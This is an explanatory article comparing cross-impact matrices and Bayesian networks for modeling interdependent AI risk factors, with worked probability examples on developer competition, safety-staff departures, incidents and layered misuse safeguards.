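# Cross-impact matrices and Bayesian networks for modeling interdependent AI risk factors

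## What a cross-impact matrix and a Bayesian network each record

Cross-impact matrices and Bayesian networks both record how uncertain developments depend on one another. A cross-impact matrix is a table with a row and a column for each development, and each cell holds a judgment of how much one development would change the probability of another if it occurred. A Bayesian network is a diagram that connects the developments with arrows, with a table of probabilities for each development. Together, the diagram and tables determine the probability of every combination of outcomes. Forecasters began using the matrix in the late 1960s, and computer scientists formalised the network in the 1980s. Both suit the study of AI risks, because competition between developers, safety work inside companies, legislation and accidents affect one another, and expert judgment often has to stand in for statistics.

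In both kinds of model, a factor is something uncertain, such as whether a law passes, that has two or more possible outcomes. A scenario consists of one outcome for each factor.

### From a game to a matrix

Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966, as Gordon recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), and first applied it in *Future*, a game they made as a promotional gift for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry *Future, a game of strategy, influence and chance* lists sixty event cards and a twenty-sided die. Each card described a future event and gave its probability, and a roll of the die settled whether the event happened. If it did, the back of the card showed how the probabilities of other events rose or fell. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed the procedure at the University of California, Los Angeles,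 expressing the influences between events as coefficients from −10 to +10. According to Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, cross-impact analysis was developed partly because the Delphi method, which collects forecasts from a panel of experts over several anonymous rounds, has no means of analysing how the forecast events interact.

The people who fill in this kind of matrix first give each event an initial probability of occurring by some future year. Then, for each pair of events, they answer Gordon's question, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" In his example from the chemical industry, a sixfold growth in the use of plastics has an initial probability of 0.15, and greater government intervention in innovation has an initial probability of 0.20. More plastics would probably increase demand for consumer protection and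 pollution control, so the imagined expert puts the probability of intervention at 0.30 if the growth in plastics occurs. With n events there are n² − n such questions, since each pair comes up in both directions.

Gordon reports two ways of understanding the initial probability. In the first applications and some later ones, experts estimated each event's probability on the assumption that none of the other events had occurred, and the analysis then adjusted the estimate for their influence. In the other approach, which Gordon calls more elegant and says is in frequent use, experts already take the other events and their likelihoods into account when giving the estimate. These are different quantities, so an analyst who does not tell the experts which one to estimate may well collect a mixture.

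The contents of the cells have also varied. Much of the later work replaced Gordon and Hayward's coefficients with conditional probabilities. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) uses a ratio, the cross-impact multiplier P(A|B)/P(A), which expresses how many times more likely A becomes when B occurs. The paper also describes a family of methods, including Cross-Impact Balances, that grade influences on an ordinal scale instead of using probabilities. The matrix of conditional probabilities is the easiest to compare with a Bayesian network, and a matrix of multipliers can be converted into one by multiplying each entry by the marginal probability of the event it affects.

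### Probabilities over several factors

The example here uses three factors, each of which either occurs or does not. C is intense competition between frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable systems), L is large numbers of safety staff leaving those companies, and I is a serious AI incident. All the figures for them below are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

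Three yes-or-no factors make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios. A joint distribution assigns a probability to each scenario, with the eight probabilities summing to 1, and it determines the probability of any outcome, alone or given others. The marginal probability of L, written P(L), is its probability when one assumes nothing about the other factors. It is the sum of the probabilities of the four scenarios in which L occurs. The conditional probability P(I|L) is the probability of I given that L occurs. It equals the total probability of the scenarios that contain both I and L, divided by P(L). Conditioning implies no order in time. Roponen and Salo point out that an event B may come after A and still raise the probability of A, since learning that B occurs is evidence about whether A did.

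A joint distribution soon becomes too large to write down directly. In an example from Roponen and Salo, eleven factors with three outcomes each yield 177,147 scenarios, and no panel of experts will assign a probability to every one. A cross-impact matrix avoids this problem by replacing judgments about whole scenarios with judgments about pairs of factors, while a Bayesian network relies on conditional independence. Two factors are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning about either one gives no further information about the other.

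### How a Bayesian network works

Pearl's *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* defines a Bayesian network, which it calls by the older name "belief network", as a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes represent propositions or variables, its arrows represent direct dependencies, and conditional probabilities measure their strength. If an arrow runs from C to L, C is a parent of L. Each factor has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its outcomes for every combination of its parents' outcomes. A factor without parents needs only its marginal probability.

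The joint distribution comes from multiplication. By the chain rule, which holds for any three factors whatever,

P(C, L, I) = P(C) × P(L|C) × P(I|C, L).

The last term requires a probability of an incident for each of the four combinations of C and L. Suppose now that the graph has an arrow from C to L and another from C to I, and no arrow between L and I. Then L is not a parent of I, it drops out of the last term, and the formula shrinks to

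P(C, L, I) = P(C) × P(L|C) × P(I|C).

In general, the probability of a scenario is the product, over all factors, of the probability of each factor's outcome given the outcomes of its parents. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) explains that this formula is one of two equivalent definitions of a Bayesian network. The other is that each factor, given its parents, is independent of its non-descendants, the factors that can't be reached from it by following arrows. A missing arrow therefore stands for a conditional independence, as it does in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which fits a Bayesian network to people's attitudes.

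In the example, intense competition (C) has a probability of 0.5. Departures (L) have a probability of 0.8 under intense competition and 0.2 without it. An incident (I) has a probability of 0.4 under intense competition and 0.1 without it. All eight scenario probabilities can be calculated from these five numbers.

| C | L | I | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.16 |
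| yes | yes | no | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.04 |
| yes | no | no | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.06 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
| no | yes | no | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| no | no | yes | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.04 |
| no | no | no | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.36 |

The last column sums to 1 because the product of the tables is a proper joint distribution whenever every line of every table is a proper set of probabilities. The course notes *Bayesian networks* indicate a proof by induction. Anyone who fills in the tables this way therefore cannot enter probabilities that contradict each other, though the probabilities may be badly wrong.

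### The matrix for the same three factors

A matrix that describes the same state of opinion follows from the eight scenarios. It needs the marginal probabilities first. P(C) is 0.5 by stipulation. Departures occur with or without competition, so

P(L) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

and in the same way

P(I) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

Two of the six conditional probabilities, P(L|C) = 0.8 and P(I|C) = 0.4, are already in the network's tables. Two more, P(C|L) and P(C|I), go in the opposite direction to the arrows and have to be calculated. Competition and departures occur together with probability 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, so P(C|L) = 0.40/0.5 = 0.8. Competition and an incident occur together with probability 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, so P(C|I) = 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. No arrow connects departures and an incident, but they occur together in two scenarios with total probability 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, so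 P(I|L) = 0.17/0.5 = 0.34 and P(L|I) = 0.17/0.25 = 0.68.

| If this occurs | Its initial probability | Probability of C becomes | Probability of L becomes | Probability of I becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, intense competition | 0.50 | – | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| L, safety staff leave | 0.50 | 0.80 | – | 0.34 |
| I, serious incident | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.68 | – |

The initial probabilities here are marginal, following the second of Gordon's two approaches. An expert who followed the first would judge each event using only the scenarios in which the other two do not occur. The same beliefs would then give about 0.14 for competition (0.06 out of 0.42), 0.2 for departures and 0.1 for an incident. The figure for competition is less than a third of its marginal probability.

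The matrix holds nine numbers and the network five. A joint distribution over three yes-or-no factors generally takes seven numbers, since the eighth probability is whatever makes the sum 1. The network has no arrow from L to I, so the table for I omits L, which saves two of the seven. A network can easily need more numbers than a matrix, however, because a conditional probability table doubles in length with each additional yes-or-no parent. The matrix in Panula-Ontto's *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight* has five events that all influence one another, and it holds 5 initial and 20 conditional probabilities. If a network could represent influences in both directions, its tables would hold 160 values, counting both outcomes of each event for every combination of the other four.

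The matrix's nine numbers omit a conditional independence that the network records, and this omission matters more than the count. In the network, departures carry no information about incidents once one knows whether competition is intense. The scenario table shows that, under intense competition, an incident has a probability of 0.16/0.40 = 0.4 if safety staff leave and 0.04/0.10 = 0.4 if they stay. Without intense competition, the probability is 0.1 in both cases. Yet the matrix has 0.34 in the cell for L and I, above the initial 0.25. The rise is real, but it comes entirely through C. News of departures raises the probability of intense competition from 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. No cell of the matrix covers all three factors, so the matrix cannot record that the link between L and I disappears when C is known. A reader who had only the matrix might mistake the 0.34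 for a direct connection.

Entering "no impact" for the pair, which leaves P(I|L) at 0.25, would not fix this. Departures and an incident would then occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Competition and an incident occur together with probability 0.20, so competition and an incident without departures would have a probability of at least 0.075. Competition without departures has a total probability of only 0.10. The new entry would therefore imply that, under intense competition, an incident has a probability of at least 0.75 if safety staff stay and at most about 0.31 if they leave. Nobody who wrote "no impact" can have meant that, so the entry is not equivalent to omitting the arrow between departures and an incident in a Bayesian network.

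The matrix in this example does not include the graph, but someone who already had the graph could recover all five of the network's numbers from the matrix's nine. P(C), P(L|C) and P(I|C) are among the nine, and the other two follow from these and the marginal probabilities of L and I: P(L|not C) = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8)/0.5 = 0.2, and by the same step P(I|not C) = 0.1. Gordon uses this calculation to find the effect of an event not occurring, so he doesn't have to ask his experts a second round of questions.

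The two descriptions of C, L and I agree only because one was calculated from the other. When experts fill in a matrix from scratch, their answers may not be coherent, meaning that no joint distribution satisfies all of them, and if they are coherent, more than one distribution may fit. The two methods also differ in how many judgments they need from experts and in how hard those judgments are to make. P(C|I) requires reasoning back from an incident to the competition that may have preceded it, while a long conditional probability table requires opinions on combinations of circumstances that nobody has ever seen. A government considering paying safety staff to stay would need further assumptions to work out, from either the 0.34 in the matrix or an arrow in a graph, how doing so would change the risk of an incident. A matrix can also record influence in both directions between two factors,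 as when competition leads to an incident and the incident then reduces competition, whereas the graph of a Bayesian network cannot contain a loop.

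## What pairwise judgments can contradict and what they leave open

A cross-impact matrix for ten yes-or-no factors holds 10 initial probabilities and 90 conditional ones. Many of these numbers constrain one another, so the experts who supply them can contradict themselves. None of the numbers involves more than two factors at once, so even a consistent matrix usually fits many joint distributions.

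### Contradictions between two events

There are two routes to the probability that events A and B both occur, and they must lead to the same number:

P(A|B) × P(B) = P(A and B) = P(B|A) × P(A).

In the matrix for competition, departures and incidents (C, L and I), the probability of both departures and an incident is 0.17, whether calculated as P(L)P(I|L) or as P(I)P(L|I). If an expert raised P(I|L) from 0.34 to 0.40 and left the other numbers alone, the first calculation would give 0.20 and the second would still give 0.17, so no joint distribution could match the matrix.

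The joint probability also has to lie within limits that depend on the two marginal probabilities:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper limit holds because two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. The lower limit matters for likely events. If A has a probability of 0.7 and B has a probability of 0.8, their probabilities add up to 1.5. The probability that at least one occurs cannot exceed 1, so the probability that both occur must be at least 0.5.

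Experts can easily exceed the upper limit without noticing. Suppose A is the passage of a licensing law for frontier AI, with probability 0.5, and B is a developer's decision to postpone a major release, with probability 0.2. An expert who thinks the law would make postponement much more likely puts P(B|A) at 0.5. Each estimate seems reasonable alone, but together they make the joint probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is more than P(B). The probability of postponement without the law would have to be (0.20 − 0.25)/0.5 = −0.1. With these marginal probabilities, P(B|A) can be at most 0.4.

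The expert could remove the contradiction by lowering P(B|A) to 0.4, raising P(B) to 0.25 or lowering P(A) to 0.4, but the arithmetic does not show which answer is wrong. The expert may also have given 0.2 as the probability of postponement if no law passes, following the first of the two approaches to initial probabilities that Gordon describes. In that case the marginal probability of postponement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35, and there is no contradiction.

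Gordon and Hayward's original procedure had no step to catch such errors. *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (Schindler, 1979), a master's thesis that reviews the early methods, repeats this criticism from Mitchell and Tydeman, two later developers of the technique. Mitchell and Tydeman also found that respondents were often unsure what the conditional question meant, and that many took "if A occurs" to mean "if A occurs first". The answers for A first and for B first then describe different sequences of events, so the product rule does not connect them. An expert who reports the effect of A on B, instead of the probability of B given A, can fail the test for a similar reason. A failed test is a reason to ask the experts what they meant before changing any numbers.

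Cross-impact multipliers remove one of these sources of contradiction. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, note that the multiplier is the same in both directions, since P(A|B)/P(A) and P(B|A)/P(B) both equal P(A and B) divided by P(A) × P(B). Experts therefore need to give only one number for each pair, and the two directions cannot contradict each other. The limits still apply, because a multiplier can be no larger than 1 divided by the greater of the two marginal probabilities. For the law and the postponement, that maximum is 2, but the expert's answers imply 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Asking only one question per pair also removes a check for confusion, which a conflicting second answer would have revealed.

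### Contradictions among three or more events

Judgments can pass every test on pairs and still be impossible together. Suppose three rival AI bills, X, Y and Z, are before the same legislature, and an expert gives each a 0.5 probability of passing. Because the bills compete for the same votes, the expert also thinks that if any one passed, the probability of each of the others would fall to 0.2. The joint probability of each pair is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, whichever bill in the pair is assumed to pass, which is within the limits of 0 and 0.5.

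The probability that at least one bill passes is the sum of the three marginal probabilities, minus the three joint probabilities of pairs, plus the probability that all three pass:

P(at least one) = 1.5 − 0.3 + P(all three) ≥ 1.2.

No probability can exceed 1, so the judgments are incoherent. Each of the three bills either passes or fails, so at least two must have the same outcome. The probabilities that X and Y agree, that X and Z agree and that Y and Z agree must therefore add up to at least 1. The expert's answers make each of these 0.2 (both bills pass with probability 0.1, and both fail with probability 0.1), for a total of 0.6. If the expert treats all three pairs alike, the conditional probabilities must be at least one third.

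The general problem is to decide whether any joint distribution satisfies a given list of judgments. Logicians call it probabilistic satisfiability. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) presents a formulation by Nilsson from 1986, which treats the probability of each scenario as an unknown. With n yes-or-no factors there are 2ⁿ unknowns, π₁, π₂ and so on, and the judgments are coherent if the system

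Aπ = p, with Σπⱼ = 1 and every πⱼ ≥ 0,

has a solution. Here p lists the judged probabilities. The table A has a row for each judgment and a column for each scenario, with a 1 where the judged event occurs in that scenario and a 0 elsewhere. A conditional probability fits into this form once the analyst multiplies it by the marginal probability of its condition. For the bills, the system has eight unknowns, three equations for marginal probabilities and three for pairs, and it has no solution.

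Probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution of moderate size is quick to check, but no known algorithm is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* explains that the problem is at least as hard as ordinary logical satisfiability, because setting every judged probability to 1 turns it into that problem. This argument uses more complicated logical formulas than a cross-impact matrix contains, but the problem remains NP-complete when restricted to marginal and pairwise probabilities.

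Computation is rarely the obstacle for the matrices that expert panels fill in. Ten factors give 1,024 unknowns, which a standard linear-programming solver handles easily. Thirty factors give more than a billion, too many to write out. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) describes column generation, an algorithm that avoids writing out the whole table. It starts with a small set of scenarios and adds others one at a time as they help to satisfy the constraints. In the worst case, it may still take very long.

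Deciding what to do when the check fails is harder because, as Salo and colleagues say, it can be difficult to tell which of many earlier statements are more wrong than the others. They therefore recommend checking during elicitation. Before each new question, a computer finds the lowest and highest answers compatible with everything the expert has already said, and the expert answers within that range.

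This prevents incoherence, but it gives earlier answers more weight than later ones. In the example of the three bills, suppose the expert has put the conditional probabilities for X with Y and for X with Z at 0.2. Then Y and Z each agree with X with a probability of only 0.2, so with a probability of at least 0.6 they both differ from X and therefore agree with each other. The program would accept no value below 0.6 for P(Z|Y), although the expert regards Y and Z as rivals too. If the expert accepts 0.6, the model becomes coherent but misrepresents the expert's opinion. It would be better to return to the first two answers.

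Most early corrections adjusted the experts' answers after they were given. Enzer's rule moved an impossible conditional probability to the nearest possible value, while SMIC, which Duperrin and Godet published in 1974, looked for scenario probabilities that matched the answers as closely as possible. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) set out requirements for admissible sets of probabilities and concluded that the method, as it then stood, had too many probability problems to be used as a quantitative technique. They still recommended it for promoting discussion and as a rough guide in forecasting.

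### What coherent answers leave open

If the experts' answers are coherent, the two conditional probabilities for a pair determine each other once the marginal probabilities are known. The 100 numbers in a matrix for ten yes-or-no factors therefore contain only 55 independent quantities: 10 marginal probabilities and 45 joint probabilities of pairs. A joint distribution over the same factors has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 free probabilities. The other 968 are the probabilities that particular groups of three or more events all occur, and the matrix has no entries for them.

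The pairwise judgments restrict the missing quantities, sometimes severely. Schindler reports that Sarin, who developed an early method for obtaining scenario probabilities, found the limits on higher-order interactions often so tight that there was no need to estimate them. The limits are fairly tight in the matrix for C, L and I. Given its nine numbers, the probability that competition, departures and an incident all occur must be between 0.12 and 0.17. The Bayesian network gives 0.16.

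Even within this narrow range, the matrix does not determine whether incidents under intense competition are more or less likely when safety staff leave. At 0.12, the probability of an incident under intense competition is 0.12/0.40 = 0.30 if they leave and (0.20 − 0.12)/0.10 = 0.80 if they stay. At 0.17, it is about 0.43 if they leave and 0.30 if they stay.

In other cases the limits are very loose. Suppose a developer has three safeguards against misuse of a model: testing before release, controls on who may use the model, and monitoring of its use. Each fails with probability 0.5. Every pair is independent, so learning that one has failed leaves the probability for each of the others at 0.5, and each pair fails together with probability 0.25. The three distributions below all satisfy these judgments.

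| Safeguards that fail | Never all three | Fully independent | All three as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| One only (for each of the three) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Two only (for each of the three pairs) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

In the first distribution, monitoring fails exactly when one of the other two safeguards fails and the other holds. In the last, it fails exactly when the other two both fail or both hold. The probability that all three safeguards fail can be any number from 0 to 0.25. It can't be higher, because no pair fails together more often than that.

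If a catastrophe requires all three failures, the matrix omits its probability. The relative uncertainty grows as the safeguards become more reliable. If each fails with a probability of 0.1, again independently in pairs, full independence would make the probability of three failures 0.1³ = 0.001, but the pairwise judgments are consistent with a probability as high as 0.01, ten times as much. With ten such safeguards, the probability that all of them fail would be one in ten billion under full independence, but the pairwise judgments would still be consistent with one in a hundred.

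A distribution like this could arise in practice if staff respond to any ordinary failure by tightening the other safeguards, so that no two ever fail for ordinary reasons at the same time. A hidden flaw, however, defeats all of them at once with a probability of 0.01. If each safeguard fails for ordinary reasons with a probability of 0.09, its total probability of failure is 0.1, and each pair fails together with a probability of 0.01, exactly as if the two were independent. An expert could answer every pairwise question correctly without mentioning the hidden flaw. The effects of the tightening and the flaw would rarely cancel exactly, and a common cause usually makes failures visibly correlated in pairs. Even so, the pairwise correlation does not determine the probability that all the safeguards fail together.

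The developers of cross-impact analysis knew about this gap. According to Schindler, Turoff left the higher-order terms out of his version of the method, "hoping that the three- or four-way interactions are small", although he also derived a measure of their strength. Dalkey argued that a cross-impact study that considered only pairs could not properly compare the likelihoods of whole scenarios, and that it would need either estimates of the higher-order interactions or a more defensible assumption about them.

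### The maximum-entropy assumption

One such assumption is to choose, from all the joint distributions that satisfy the judgments, the one with the greatest entropy. The entropy of a joint distribution is

H = −Σ P(s) log P(s),

where the sum runs over all scenarios s. It is highest when every scenario is equally likely and zero when one scenario is certain. Maximising it spreads probability over the scenarios as evenly as the judgments permit, so the result contains no dependence beyond what they require.

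The solution has a definite form. Write xᵢ = 1 if event i occurs and xᵢ = 0 if it does not. Provided that the judgments do not force any scenario to have a probability of zero, the maximum-entropy distribution is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ θᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ θᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ).

The number θᵢ adjusts how often event i occurs, and θᵢⱼ adjusts how often i and j occur together. The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The form follows from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which introduces one adjustable number for each constraint. Ten factors therefore have 55 values of θ to match their 55 independent judgments. The formula has no term that multiplies three x's together because no judgment concerns three events.

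This distribution is a pairwise Markov random field, which can be drawn as an undirected graph. A line joins events i and j when θᵢⱼ is not zero. If θᵢⱼ is zero, the two events are conditionally independent given all the others. The lines have no direction because the product xᵢxⱼ is the same in either order. The two conditional probabilities for a pair don't determine a direction either, because both follow from the same joint probability.

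For the three safeguards, every θᵢⱼ is zero and the maximum-entropy distribution is the fully independent one, with a probability of 0.125 that all of them fail. For competition (C), departures (L) and an incident (I), the method yields θ = log 16 ≈ 2.77 for C and L, θ = log 6 ≈ 1.79 for C and I, and θ = 0 for L and I. The resulting distribution matches all eight scenario probabilities of the Bayesian network, with no direct link between departures and incidents, although the matrix has 0.34 in their cell. The method does not recover the directions of the arrows, because a graph with arrows from C to both L and I expresses the same independence as a chain from L through C to I, or the reverse chain.

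Filling in missing probabilities by maximum entropy fails to reproduce a network in which two causes act together. Suppose two safeguards fail independently, each with probability 0.5, and a network has an arrow from each to an incident. The incident has probability 0.9 if both fail and 0.1 otherwise. An analyst who had only this network's marginal and pairwise probabilities, and filled in the rest by maximum entropy, would get different probabilities for the incident given the state of both safeguards.

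| Safeguards that fail | Probability of an incident in the network | Probability under maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| One only | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In the network's table for the incident, the failure of one safeguard matters only if the other has failed too. This is a three-way interaction, and the pairwise form has no term for it. The closest pairwise approximation adds a link between the two safeguards, which are not directly linked in the network.

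An analyst can use the chain rule to rewrite any joint distribution, including this one, as a Bayesian network, but must first put the factors in some order, and the rewriting usually adds arrows. For example, when an undirected graph joins four factors in a ring, no directed acyclic graph expresses exactly the same independences. The arrows in a Bayesian network converted from a maximum-entropy distribution therefore reflect the analyst's choice of order, and readers should not take them for the experts' opinions.

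Maximum entropy can underestimate risk. For the three safeguards, it gives 0.125 when the judgments allow up to 0.25, and 0.001 when they allow up to 0.01. Salo and colleagues stress that safety-critical work often needs estimates that do not fall below the true risk, and they compute lower and upper bounds on the risk instead of choosing a single distribution. Maximum entropy is a reasonable default for someone who needs one number, but the experts have not endorsed the even spread of probability it assumes.

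### What a Bayesian network guarantees

A Bayesian network avoids both incoherence and incompleteness because it specifies a probability table for each factor given its parents. Any valid set of these tables defines exactly one joint distribution, as with C, L and I.

Each scenario's probability is a product of table entries, so it can't be negative. To prove that these probabilities sum to 1, we can list the factors so that parents always come before their children, which is possible because the graph has no cycles. The last factor in the list has no children, so its outcome appears only in its own table. For any outcomes of its parents, the entries in that table sum to 1, so summing over its outcomes removes it from the product. Repeating this step back through the list leaves 1.

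In the resulting distribution, the probability of a factor's outcome given its parents' outcomes also equals the entry in the factor's table, for every combination of parents' outcomes that can occur. If an expert enters 0.4 for an incident under intense competition, the finished model has P(I|C) = 0.4. By contrast, a program that repairs an incoherent matrix has to change at least one of the expert's answers.

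The guarantee of coherence covers only the numbers in the tables. In the example with C, L and I, the tables imply that P(I) = 0.25. If the analyst also asks the expert for the overall probability of an incident and the expert says 0.4, the two figures contradict each other, just as judgments in a matrix can. Networks are coherent because the expert never has to give the same information twice, but this also means that an expert can make a serious mistake without producing a contradiction. Someone who swapped the two figures for departures, entering 0.2 under intense competition and 0.8 without it, would still have a coherent network, and even P(I) would stay at 0.25. To catch such mistakes, an analyst has to add redundant questions, for instance by calculating P(C|I) from the tables and asking the expert whether the result is believable.

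The network for C, L and I needs only five numbers to define a complete joint distribution because it has no arrow between departures and an incident, and so treats them as independent at each level of competition. Under that assumption, the probability that both occur is 0.17. If the five numbers are correct but the assumption is false, other values are possible. Under intense competition, departures have a probability of 0.8 and an incident 0.4, so the two can occur together with any probability from 0.2 to 0.4. Without intense competition, the range is 0 to 0.1. Each level of competition has a probability of 0.5, so the overall probability that both occur can be anything from 0.10 to 0.25, but the network's output shows only 0.17.

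Likewise, a network that contains only the three safeguards and no arrows gives a probability of 0.125 that all fail, as maximum entropy does. If a hidden flaw can defeat them together, the analyst can add it as a factor with an arrow to each safeguard, but only after thinking of it. The analyst could instead avoid assuming any independence by connecting every pair of factors with an arrow, but for ten yes-or-no factors the tables would then require 1,023 separate probabilities, as many as the joint distribution.

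However, each omitted arrow contributes to an assumption that the analyst can check with the experts. For the arrow between departures and an incident, the analyst can ask whether news of departures would change their estimate of the risk if they already knew how intense the competition was. If they say it would, the analyst adds the arrow.

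## Methods that turn cross-impact judgments into a full probability model

To get scenario probabilities from a matrix of expert judgments, an analyst has to deal with the matrix's contradictions and gaps. Salo and colleagues prevent contradictions while the experts are answering but don't fill the gaps, so their method gives a range of possible risks. Roponen and Salo accept contradictory answers, fit a single joint distribution to them and represent it as a Bayesian network. Panula-Ontto simulates the future many times and counts how often each outcome occurs.

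### Upper and lower bounds on risk

In the method of Salo and colleagues, experts can give ranges rather than exact values for multipliers, marginal probabilities and conditional probabilities. For instance, they can say that a major earthquake makes the rapid decay of a barrier between 1.6 and 7 times as likely. The unknowns are the probabilities of the scenarios, and each statement rules out some joint distributions.

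Ranges for marginal and conditional probabilities produce linear constraints, which solvers handle easily. Multipliers are harder. If M is the multiplier for A and B, then

P(A and B) = M × P(A) × P(B),

and both P(A) and P(B) are sums of unknown scenario probabilities. Their product makes the constraint quadratic, and averaging two acceptable distributions can then produce an unacceptable one. Such problems need specialised solvers, and they become difficult when there are many factors.

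To get from probabilities to risk, the analyst also needs u(s), the probability of unacceptable harm in each scenario s. The total risk is

R = Σ u(s) P(s),

and a solver finds the highest and lowest values of R that the experts' statements allow. If the highest value is below the tolerable level, the analyst can call the system safe. If the lowest value is above that level, the system is unsafe. When the tolerable level lies between the two, the experts have to supply more information.

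Salo and colleagues demonstrate the method on a nuclear-waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. Nine factors, such as earthquakes, water flux and how fast barriers degrade, give 1,152 scenarios. The risk is the probability that the radiation dose to humans exceeds a safety threshold. With ranges for the marginal probabilities alone, it could be as high as 0.576. Adding ranges for the multipliers between directly linked factors lowered this upper bound only to 0.571. It fell to 0.427 when they also required six of the factors to be almost independent of one another, with every multiplier between 0.995 and 1.005.

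Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from statements that two factors are almost unrelated. A busy expert filling in a matrix of AI risks might skip the cells for such pairs.

The example does not test how well experts can supply the ranges, because these were sampled from an existing Bayesian network of the repository. The paper stresses that the results are illustrative and are not evidence about whether Dessel is safe. Earlier estimates of the risk in each of the 1,152 scenarios were also available. Without them, experts would have to judge u(s) themselves, perhaps by assuming that it depends on only two or three of the factors.

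This method adds very little to what the experts have said. Even the bound of 0.427 allows the six factors to depend on one another in groups of three or more, because the near-independence requirement applies only to pairs. However, the range may be too wide to settle a decision.

### Fitting one distribution to contradictory answers

Roponen and Salo drop the requirement that the answers be consistent. They explain why with the example of Soisalo, an invented island nation that produces most of its electricity from imported gas and wants to switch to carbon-free sources. The example has three possible outcomes for nuclear output in 2060, four for renewable output and three for storage capacity, which makes 36 scenarios. An imagined observer gives a marginal probability for every outcome and a multiplier for every pair of outcomes from different factors. The multipliers look reasonable,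 but the twelve joint probabilities that these answers imply for nuclear and renewable output add up to 1.014 instead of 1.

Such errors are hard to avoid. Salo and colleagues show that the multipliers in each row of a block must average 1 when weighted by the probabilities of the column outcomes, and that those in each column must average 1 when weighted by the probabilities of the row outcomes. Few people could fill a block with round numbers that meet all these conditions.

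The fitting procedure of Roponen and Salo deals with one factor at a time:

1. The analyst puts the factors in order and takes the marginal probabilities of the first one as given.
2. For the second factor, a solver chooses a probability for each outcome given each outcome of the first. These must reproduce the second factor's marginal probabilities exactly. Among the choices that do, the solver looks for the smallest sum of squared errors, Σ [P(A and B) − M × P(A) × P(B)]², over all pairs of outcomes that have a multiplier.
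3. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives a joint distribution over the first two factors, which stays fixed from then on.
4. The solver repeats the second step for the third factor, given every combination of outcomes of the first two, and continues until it reaches the last factor.

The result is always coherent because it is a product of valid conditional distributions, but it may not represent the experts' opinions. In the earlier example of the licensing law and the postponed release, the expert's answers imply a multiplier of 2.5, but the marginal probabilities allow at most 2. The solver reduces the multiplier to 2, which makes the probability of postponement without the law zero.

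The expert never said that a developer would postpone a release only if the law passed. The mistake may have been in the marginal probability of postponement, but the procedure cannot correct it there because it holds all marginal probabilities fixed and adjusts only the multipliers.

Minimizing squared errors in joint probabilities also gives rare outcomes little weight. If two outcomes each have a probability of 0.5, an error of 1 in their multiplier changes their joint probability by 0.25. If they each have a probability of 0.1, the same error changes it by only 0.01, and the squared error is 625 times smaller. When the experts' answers conflict, the solver will therefore tend to fit the multipliers for rare outcomes least closely, though these may be the most important ones in a study of catastrophes. As a partial remedy, Roponen and Salo's method identifies the multipliers that the fit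 has changed most, measured either directly or by the effect on joint probabilities, so that the experts can revise them.

### From judgments of irrelevance to a Bayesian network

Experts can also say that two factors are irrelevant to each other once the outcomes of certain other factors are known. In Soisalo, nuclear power and energy storage are irrelevant to each other once the outcome for renewables is known, since storage balances the variable output of wind and solar power. The analyst leaves that block of the matrix empty. An empty block still allows nuclear power and storage to be correlated through renewables, whereas a block filled with multipliers of 1 would rule out any correlation. "No impact" in the cell for departures and incidents wrongly ruled out correlation in the same way. Roponen and Salo believe that theirs is the first cross-impact method to include conditional independence.

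The blocks the experts fill in determine the graph. A factor's parents are the earlier factors relevant to it, so the arrows follow the order the analyst chose. The solver then finds the factor's probabilities only for combinations of its parents' outcomes, and these probabilities form its conditional probability table. Alternatively, the experts can draw the graph first and give multipliers only for the factors it connects.

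For competition, departures and an incident (C, L and I), this procedure recovers the original Bayesian network exactly. The experts supply five numbers, matching the network's five parameters: the three marginal probabilities, a multiplier of 1.6 for C and L, and another of 1.6 for C and I. They also judge that L and I are independent given C, which replaces a third multiplier.

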